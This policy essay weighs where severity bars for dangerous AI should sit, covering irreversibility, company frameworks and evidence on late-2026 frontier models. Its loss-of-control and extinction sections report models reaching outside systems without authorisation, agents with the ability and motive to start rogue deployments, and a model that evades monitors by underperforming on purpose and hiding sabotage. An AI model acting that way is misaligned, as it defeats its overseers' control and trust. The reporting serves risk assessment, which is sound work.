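| The company stops the harm after one year, and no damage remains | 90 |
| It stops the harm after one year, but a tenth of the yearly damage continues | 31 |
| It stops the harm after one year, but stopping it costs 60 | 30 |
| It takes five years to stop the harm | 18 |
| Nobody can ever stop the harm | 4.5 |

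*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that drastic measures to contain an AI system after a loss of control, such as restricting critical infrastructure, would cause severe damage that people would also have to repair. Officials may even have to keep networks disabled while they restore power, so that the system stays contained. The guide therefore recommends setting in advance how much damage an incident must do before such measures are worthwhile.

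The example also shows how far irreversibility moves the capability limit. Suppose L is fixed at 90 and the chance that the system is harmful rises with its capability. If the company can stop the harm after a year, deploying now is better than waiting when this chance is below 10%. If nobody can stop the harm, the chance must be below about 0.55%. This lowers the limit by a little over four doublings of risk, compared with 6.6 for the 100-fold change in the severity bar considered earlier.

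### What if waiting teaches nothing?

Now suppose that the company would know no more after a year of waiting than it does today. Each year of using the unstoppable system has an expected value of 9 − 0.1L. If L is below 90, this value is positive, and the company should deploy now because waiting would lose a year of it. If L is above 90, the company should never deploy. Waiting a year and then deploying is therefore never the best option.

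*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the authorities decided about development. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers can learn a lot from laboratory tests before release, but they may not find out how criminals will adapt a model until criminals have it.

If the danger can be discovered only by using the system, and the company can stop the harm after a year, caution looks much less attractive. Deploying now is better than never deploying as long as L is below 1,800, because deployment carries a 10% chance of one bad year and a 90% chance of 20 good ones.

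A small release can restore much of the case for caution. Suppose the company lets 5% of its customers use the unstoppable system for a year, the harm is also only 5% as large, and the company still learns what it needs to know. Deploying to everybody at once is then the better choice only if L is below 4.5, the same limit as when waiting revealed the answer. This works for harms that grow with the number of users, but not for a biological weapon, since one customer might be enough to start an epidemic.

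Anyone who proposes a delay on these grounds should therefore be able to say what people will learn from it. A delay can have other benefits that the example leaves out, such as time to stockpile vaccines or fix vulnerable software, and these don't depend on learning anything new about the model.

It's also unclear how much waiting is usually worth. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. There seem to be no comparable estimates for AI.

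### Sunstein's principle

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the economists' argument into a rule for regulators, the *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. With AI, this might mean delaying a release or spending money to maintain a reliable way to shut a system down. His separate principle for catastrophes calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. A harm can fall under one principle and not the other, since some small losses are permanent and some enormous ones can be repaired.

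An obvious objection is that every death is irreversible. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Somebody who plays tennis all afternoon can't get that afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but nobody thinks it deserves a special principle. He concludes that if "irreversible" only means "permanent", irreversibility is one aspect of how serious a harm is.

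A severity bar of 50 deaths already counts each death as a permanent loss, so a regulator who lowered it because death is irreversible would be counting the same thing twice. The option argument concerns whether the authorities can still end an attack after the first 50 deaths and prevent the next 5,000.

Sunstein also describes a second meaning of irreversibility, in which people lose something unique. Money can't replace an extinct species, even if people would pay only a limited amount to save it. The same could be true of a language, or of a country's ability to govern itself. He doesn't think regulators can use this idea to determine how much precaution to take, but it is a reason to be wary of scales that convert every harm into dollars.

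A harder objection is that caution can also cause irreversible losses. In the worked example, waiting a year loses an expected 9, and that year cannot be recovered. If the system would have helped researchers find a new treatment, some patients will die during the delay. Sunstein's example is that cutting fossil fuel use may lead to more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks too. He adds that the people who pay for the option may be those who can least afford it.

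Irreversibility doesn't always favour restricting AI, and the regulator has to compare the permanent losses on each side. If the safe system's benefits were 100 a year instead of 10, the limit for the version whose harm can't be stopped would rise from 4.5 to 45, still far below the 900 that would apply if the company could stop the harm after a year.

Flexibility isn't always good either. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would make a bad decision when he heard the Sirens. A company that expects commercial pressure to weaken its judgement might want to commit to a capability limit in advance, even though this leaves it less free to respond to new information.

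### How OpenAI and Meta use irreversibility

One of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track closely is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes almost the same test among its four criteria.

Because of the word "or", the test excludes only harms that are both gradual and remediable. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage in a day would pass even if people could repair everything, and so would a slow harm with no remedy.

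The test seems to have influenced what OpenAI tracks. The company gave AI self-improvement its own category partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities might be impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion because the risks did not fit its criteria, but did not specify which criterion they failed. It also thinks many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions.

Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail the test because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them, and says it handles these through other safety processes. But it doesn't seem to apply the test very strictly. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes large-scale fraud in which criminals win their victims' trust before stealing from them. Such fraud could take months to do catastrophic damage, and banks and police could disrupt it during that time.

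Meta's treatment of loss of control is also hard to reconcile with the test. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot feasibly regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems. But it tests for earlier outcomes, in which the company can no longer evaluate a system before deployment or monitor it in operation. Engineers could often repair a broken monitor. Meta says it starts there because many routes to catastrophe pass through the same few failures, and it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This fits the option argument well, since the company would be acting while it still could.

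The test's main weakness is that it can leave out slow but enormous harms. An AI product that contributes to 500 deaths a year will have contributed to 10,000 after 20 years, well above OpenAI's severity bar of thousands. Because the company could withdraw the product at any time, a reviewer might class the harm as remediable at the start. But if the company leaves it on the market for those 20 years, the product contributes to as many deaths as it would if it could not be withdrawn.

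This has happened with other technologies. Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and public health experts warned about it within a few years. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

A reasonable defence of the test is that policies like OpenAI's mainly govern what a company must do before it releases a model, and they matter most for harms that nobody can correct afterwards. Regulators and ordinary product-safety teams have more time to deal with slow harms. But relying on them works only if they are looking for those harms and have the power to stop them. Gradual disempowerment is an especially awkward case because people could remedy it easily at first but perhaps not at all by the end. The final state would meet OpenAI's test, but by the time anyone could prove that it had arrived, it would be too late to act.

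### Who has to act, and how fast?

Whether people can stop a harm depends partly on how quickly it spreads. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a large sell order set off a chain reaction among automated traders that briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within fifteen minutes. That was too fast for a committee to meet, so regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Gomez and colleagues note that coordination between countries takes hours or days. If an attack doubled in size every two hours, it would grow 64-fold before a response that took 12 hours, and about 4,000-fold before one that took a day.

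The people who could act may also be unprepared. In a report on preventing serious AI incidents, The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, found that response capacity "exists on paper only". A harm that a well-prepared government could contain in a day may be irreversible in practice if nobody has rehearsed the response or has the authority to order it.

Success can also make a system harder to withdraw. Sunstein discusses a ruling by the American judge Stephen Breyer, who observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. A company may be able to switch off a new model in minutes, but five years later hospitals and banks may rely on it, and switching it off could do serious harm. If the model itself were causing harm, the company would then have a strong reason to hesitate, and that harm would last longer or be more damaging to stop. Both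 lower the limit in the worked example.

The way a company releases a model also matters, because it can usually withdraw a model kept on its own servers but not one whose weights it has published. With an L of 50, the model in the example would be acceptable for immediate release on the company's servers, but it would be more than ten times over the limit if the company published the weights and nobody could stop the harm. Meta has released many open models, and its policy requires safeguards suited to how it plans to release each one. But anyone who stole a hosted model's weights could publish them, so a developer can justify the higher limit only if its security is good enough to prevent that.

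## Which limits have current AI models already passed?

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their best models as past the limit for mass-casualty harm, and release them with added safeguards. OpenAI's newest models have also passed its highest threshold for cyberattacks, though it's debatable whether that puts them past a limit for civilisational damage. Nobody has shown that a current model could cause an irreversible loss of control or human extinction. But outside reviewers doubt that existing tests would reveal a serious risk of losing control.

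### Two reasons for treating a model as dangerous

A company may treat a model as past a threshold because tests show that the model has the capability, or because the tests fail to show that it doesn't. If a test is so easy that every good model passes it, it can't show that any of them is safe. "We could not rule it out" may therefore reflect poor tests as much as a strong model, while "we showed that it can" is much better evidence of danger. Companies have reached both conclusions since 2025:

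| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's, for known weapons | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level for biology | Could not rule it out |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's, for known weapons | Treated as past it |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's, for known weapons | Past it |
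| Later in 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's, for novel weapons | Not past it, with some uncertainty |
| August 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Past it |

### Mass-casualty harm

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did so without being sure that the model had reached the threshold, according to the AI news site gentic.news. Two months later, OpenAI gave its first High classification for biology to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI also did this as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm.

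The evidence has since become more direct. In June 2026 Anthropic only "treated" Claude Mythos 5 as having the capability. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

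*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to a critic. Amodei wrote that trials of how much the company's models help people with biology had concerning results, and that the company had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons. These claims are relevant to two quantities in Righetti's threat model, the share of people who could make a virus and the share who would try. Amodei had a reason to stress the threat because he was defending Anthropic's safety record. Some of the people the company blocked might also have failed anyway.

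A regulator would need to know the yearly chance of an attack to work out how far past the limit these models are, and none of this gives that figure. If Mythos 5.1 without safeguards helped people as much as Righetti's virology coach, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, which is more than the half-point tolerance in the first section's example.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos. A more capable successor is very unlikely to have lost the skills that put Mythos 5.1 past the threshold, so both 5.2 models are probably past it too. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra is probably past OpenAI's High level for biology.

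The safeguards have had gaps. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a disclosure in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July. A gap in one of the company's automated filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Because of this, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low". During such a gap, a model past the limit has less protection than its developer believes.

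### Cyberattacks too small to count

Attackers already use AI agents, so far without causing a catastrophe. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software that security teams use to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with better models accessed through illegal resellers. They reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October.

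The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI agents mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The agents were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

The agency described no deaths and no losses close to $1 billion. Under California's single-incident rule, 1,000 separate attacks costing $2 million each would not count as a catastrophe, although they would cost $2 billion in total.

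Small attacks can increase without an equal increase in very large ones. According to the NCSC, the tools give typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. This suggests that AI has so far made common attacks more frequent but has done little to make rare ones possible. A regulator who estimated the chance of a catastrophe from the number of small attacks and an α taken from older data might therefore set the limit too low.

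### Civilisational damage

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model meets the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has independent evidence of this skill. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

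KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably at or above the Critical level that GPT-6 Astra reached, since it did the same job for less than half the cost.

Breaking into this network is still far from civilisational damage. The network represents a research company's computers, not the control systems of a power grid. The test had no security team watching or responding, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI cautions that the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or do harm in a live network.

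The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Most such attacks would probably fall far short of a civilisational catastrophe. A regulator that tolerates very little harm might therefore conclude that these models have passed its limit, while one that requires a credible route to worldwide damage probably would not.

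In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because the threshold is about replacing rare experts, and a model can significantly help a team without doing that. But a regulator worried about a new pandemic might set the limit lower, at significant help to such attackers.

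MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it knew of for this threshold was introduced in May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences. If trials with human scientists take months and new models arrive every few months, a company may have to decide before it has good results. For now, Anthropic applies protections against both known and novel weapons, though it thinks its models have passed only the threshold for known ones.

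### Loss of control

Whether models have passed the limit for loss of control depends heavily on how it is defined. On a literal reading of the EU's Code, they probably have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

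Anthropic found three of these incidents in July 2026 by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The incidents were easy to contain, so they don't meet the 2026 Safety Report's requirement that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. But the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a model that tried to hide its behaviour might have been harder to find.

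People disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a configuration error rather than misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, objected to the letter, and Anthropic later backed away from that position. A model that attacks a real company it has mistaken for a simulated one isn't necessarily resisting human control. It would be more worrying if the model had evidence that the company was real and continued the attack anyway.

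METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), produced with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of a more serious problem, a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. In a June progress report, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. Starting a rogue deployment is easier than keeping it going once people try to shut it down, so the finding isn't evidence that control would be impossible to regain.

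OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the earlier model. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, but better concealment could also reduce the number of flags. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the new model were as easy to monitor as the old one.

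Anthropic's August Risk Report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The report discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately. For both, Anthropic thinks safeguards would likely prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment were known or appeared only in some situations. It thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to work if a model had severe hidden misalignment in every situation. Anthropic's case that the risk is low therefore depends a good deal on its belief that such misalignment is very unlikely.

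Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

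The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Doubt about the methods makes a reassuring result less useful. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If they catch only half, the chance is still about 5%.

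The reason the risk is low also matters. A company can reuse good safeguards with its next model, though it may need to strengthen them. But if the current model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, that is very little evidence that the next one will be safe.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It doesn't specify how severe a catastrophe must be. Faster progress gives developers less time to test models and build safeguards before other limits are reached. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough to meet the threshold.

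For most of 2026 Anthropic judged that its models hadn't reached this threshold, but became less sure. In February it said ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult". In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes chose the wrong measures of success in open-ended work.

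In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to tell strong models apart.

METR then examined internal data and estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that AI's help with research was probably the main reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning.

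On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy allows the company to do this if it observes or expects the required acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration therefore doesn't show that any released model can double the rate of progress.

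METR's estimate is also inconclusive. It covers well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in open-ended research, and it compares current progress with a later period than the one in Anthropic's definition. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

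If the pace of progress has roughly doubled, an assurance based on models' limited capabilities will hold for about half as long. Models that would once have taken two years to reach the limit for loss of control might now take only one.

### Extinction

There is no test of whether a model could kill everyone, and the available evidence is very indirect. One approach is to look for the capabilities that RAND considered necessary for doing so. Current models have some of these capabilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra can sometimes hide sabotage from its monitors and break into a well-defended simulated network. But these results don't show that any model can control enough physical systems to kill everyone, or keep operating without people to maintain its hardware.

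METR judged that July's models posed a low catastrophic risk, which suggests that their extinction risk was also low, because extinction is a kind of catastrophe. Its judgement didn't include a probability, though, and models have since improved.

Other evidence is expert opinion. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one researcher's estimate, made after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe a November statement, signed by more than 1,000 people including Nobel laureates, about the severe risks of Anthropic's work. Both are good evidence that some well-informed people are worried about where AI development is heading, but they don't show that models already in use could cause extinction.

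### How wide is the useful-but-safe range?

Without added safeguards, the range of useful models that remain under the limit looks roughly like this:

| Notion of danger | Status of the best models in late 2026 | Useful-but-safe range without added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty harm | Passed, by the companies' own judgement | May end around the level of mid-2025 models |
| Civilisational damage | Disputed; Critical cyber threshold passed, novel-weapons threshold probably not | Perhaps includes the best current models, but with little margin |
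| Irreversible loss of control | Probably not passed, but the tests are weak | Probably includes current models; margin unknown and perhaps shrinking quickly |
| Extinction | No direct evidence that any model has passed it | Includes current models; upper end unknown |

The mid-2025 boundary is cautious and the true limit could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic and OpenAI added protections to those models before they had shown that the models were dangerous. Even the cautious range includes many useful models, since people were already using AI for programming, writing and research before May 2025.

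Passing a limit hasn't stopped companies from releasing models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both generally available. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which takes significant computing power. If safeguards like this work, they extend the useful-but-safe range to models that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

Developers can't rely on safeguards for models that anyone can download, because users can remove them. AISI's work suggests that open models are four to six months behind the best models, and the NCSC expects open models to match the cyber skills of the Astra models during 2027. If the delay is similar in biology, open models matched Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent by about January 2026. They would then have reached the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI first decided that their own models needed extra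 protection.

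## Should the bar be high, low or set at several levels?

On present evidence, Claude Mythos 5.1 counts as dangerous if the bar is mass casualties but not if it is human extinction. There are good arguments for both a high bar and a low one.

### The case for a high bar

Few people are qualified to test whether a model helps with pandemic viruses, and every other danger on a company's list competes for money and attention. This is close to OpenAI's stated reason for its high bar, which is that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) also favours a short list. It recommends special safety policies for risks with four features:

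- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools offer.
- The harm could be very large, for example tens of billions of dollars of damage.
- There is a credible route to the harm.
- The harm could be sudden or irreversible.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments generally recognise dangers of this kind, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. If so, countries could agree on a high bar more easily than on a low one. The Forum's members are companies that write these policies, so they benefit from a short list, but the argument could still be right.

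A high bar also restricts fewer useful systems. A low bar requires filters on more models and subjects, and a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher. This is mostly an inconvenience when a company runs the model on its own servers. But users can remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, so a low bar may amount to a ban on publishing such a model.

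The third argument is that ordinary law already deals with smaller harms. If a company's product contributes to 50 deaths, families can sue and regulators can order changes. At the US government's figure of about $13 million per death, those deaths would cost $650 million, which a large AI company could pay. A million deaths would cost $13 trillion, which no company could pay. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, and special rules are most useful for those.

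### The case for a low bar

Small disasters are easier to learn from because there are more of them. Suppose that attackers using AI kill a few people about ten times a year, and a new model doubles the rate. A regulator who counts 20 attacks the next year can be fairly sure that something has changed, since at the old rate 20 or more attacks would happen by chance in only about one year in 300. Now suppose that the model also doubles the chance of an attack with 5,000 deaths, from one in 1,000 per year to one in 500. Even at the doubled rate, there is a 98% chance that no such attack happens in the next ten years, so the regulator would probably learn almost nothing.

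But small disasters warn of large ones only if the two have similar causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Similarly, the recent rise in small AI-assisted cyberattacks may be a poor guide to the chance of a huge one.

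Some of the best warnings involve no deaths. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters was probably a better warning of a chemical or biological attack than a count of ordinary poisonings would be. This is a good reason to make companies report near misses, but they could report them under a high bar too.

A low bar also leaves a margin for error. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend setting the threshold at roughly "substantial" risk, before it becomes "severe". They consider this margin necessary because tests can miss capabilities and attackers can get around virtually all current safeguards. For models that anyone will be able to download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

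But most of this margin concerns capability, and a regulator could combine it with any severity bar. A rule with an extinction bar and a very early capability threshold might be stricter than a rule with a 50-death bar and no margin. Putting the margin in the severity bar does let people outside the company see it, while they usually can't tell how far a capability threshold is from the point of real danger.

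Supporters of a low bar can also reply that it is less burdensome than its critics expect. OpenAI's two policies set very different bars for the number of deaths, yet their capability thresholds are nearly the same. When models have passed the mass-casualty limit, companies have added safeguards rather than withholding the models. A filter that stops help with a pandemic virus can probably stop help with anthrax too, with little extra work.

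Ordinary law is not always enough for smaller harms. Courts usually act after people have died. If an attacker is abroad, there may be nobody to prosecute, and the developer can argue that the attacker alone was responsible.

If all the best models are above a low bar, the label "dangerous" no longer helps anyone decide which of them needs the most attention, even if they have safeguards. This is already close to happening with the mass-casualty limit.

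### Figures or words?

Outsiders can check whether a disaster reached a figure such as California's. If the policy says "severe" instead, a company that wants to release a model can decide that the likely harm is only "significant", and nobody can prove it wrong.

A numerical threshold can look more exact than the evidence behind it. California's legislators halved their casualty threshold without publishing a reason, and no forecast of AI attacks is good enough to distinguish a risk of 50 casualties from a risk of 100.

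Probabilities are just as hard to pin down. Raman and colleagues note that a developer could compare either its average estimate or the top of its range with the threshold. Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help was 1%, and the 90% range went up to 13%. If the limit were 2%, the model would pass on the central estimate, but the high estimate would be more than six times the limit. A rule therefore needs to specify which estimate counts. When the range includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend further testing with a larger sample.

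A figure for severity is also of little use without a figure for probability. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve developers' safety policies. They scored each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, which covered how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

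Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the twelve companies combined a severity and a probability into a tolerance.

One of the criteria was simply that a company describe a tolerance for every risk, in words or figures. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion, which didn't cover loss of control. A clear description of a scenario can therefore be more useful than a number that covers only some risks. Campos and colleagues accept descriptions of severity in the short term, as long as the probability is a number.

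The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague policy could score worse than one that clearly stated a far too loose tolerance. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also developed the framework behind the criteria and helped G42 write the policy that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

The low scores have different explanations. A company that copied the best practices would get 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

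### The risks nobody has listed

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say they think vague tolerances are part of a larger problem. They wrote the article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed five companies' policies from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after adding safeguards.

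Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. People need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they still can't detect. They argue that AI companies' policies make a reasonable attempt to avoid the detectable mines but largely ignore the undetectable ones. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company can leave out a risk if it shows that the risk is small, but that failing to understand a risk doesn't show this.

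They also object that companies identify individual risks without estimating the total. Suppose there are ten separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of one in 2,000. Each is within a tolerance of one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about one in 200. Campos and colleagues would address this with a risk budget. A company would set one limit on total risk and divide it between capabilities, so a larger allowance for coding would leave less for biology. This helps with the risks the company has identified, but it would still have to guess how much to set aside for the others.

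Collman and colleagues want companies to publish such guesses so that critics can challenge them. But nobody can check a guess about unknown dangers, and a company could choose a low one. The three writers believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding, so they would probably reject any number low enough to justify continuing. Still, once a company has published a number, people can at least see when it changes, which is much harder with a word like "acceptable".

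### What happens when a model crosses the line?

The consequences of passing a threshold affect whether a company will admit to passing it. Williams and Freund examine this problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and stopped setting out safeguards two levels ahead.

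One of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since that would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict response can therefore make a threshold less reliable as a warning, however high or low the severity bar is.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a strong public signal of danger, and they don't expect a report admitting high risk to cause the same reaction. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

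They also welcomed the addition of a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports in which Anthropic explains its decisions to continue. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic's later conduct fits the argument about incentives. Under the February policy, meeting the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research mainly committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant safety goals. Anthropic might have been slower to make its November declaration if the policy had required a pause. But this is only one case, and METR had already published evidence of faster progress.

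### Several bars with different responses

A regulator can reduce this problem by attaching less burdensome responses to low bars and more burdensome ones to high bars. If every bar had the same response, the lowest would trigger it first and the others might never matter.

Koessler and colleagues describe a simple way to set the bar at several levels, with two risk thresholds like those British regulators use for industrial hazards. If a risk falls between the two, an AI company might have to reduce it as far as is reasonable, run more tests, or notify a regulator who can veto the release. Critics of this approach say that "reasonable" is too vague and that it can make companies too cautious.

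Raman and colleagues base their levels mainly on how much danger a model adds. A small but detectable increase should lead to more tests and early work on safeguards, but it shouldn't count as intolerable, because that would discourage developers from using sensitive tests. The intolerable level starts at around a substantial increase. The response also depends on the risk. A model that helps with weapons might have to be stopped, while restricting certain uses might be enough for misinformation. They define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, so two evaluators could easily disagree about where it starts.

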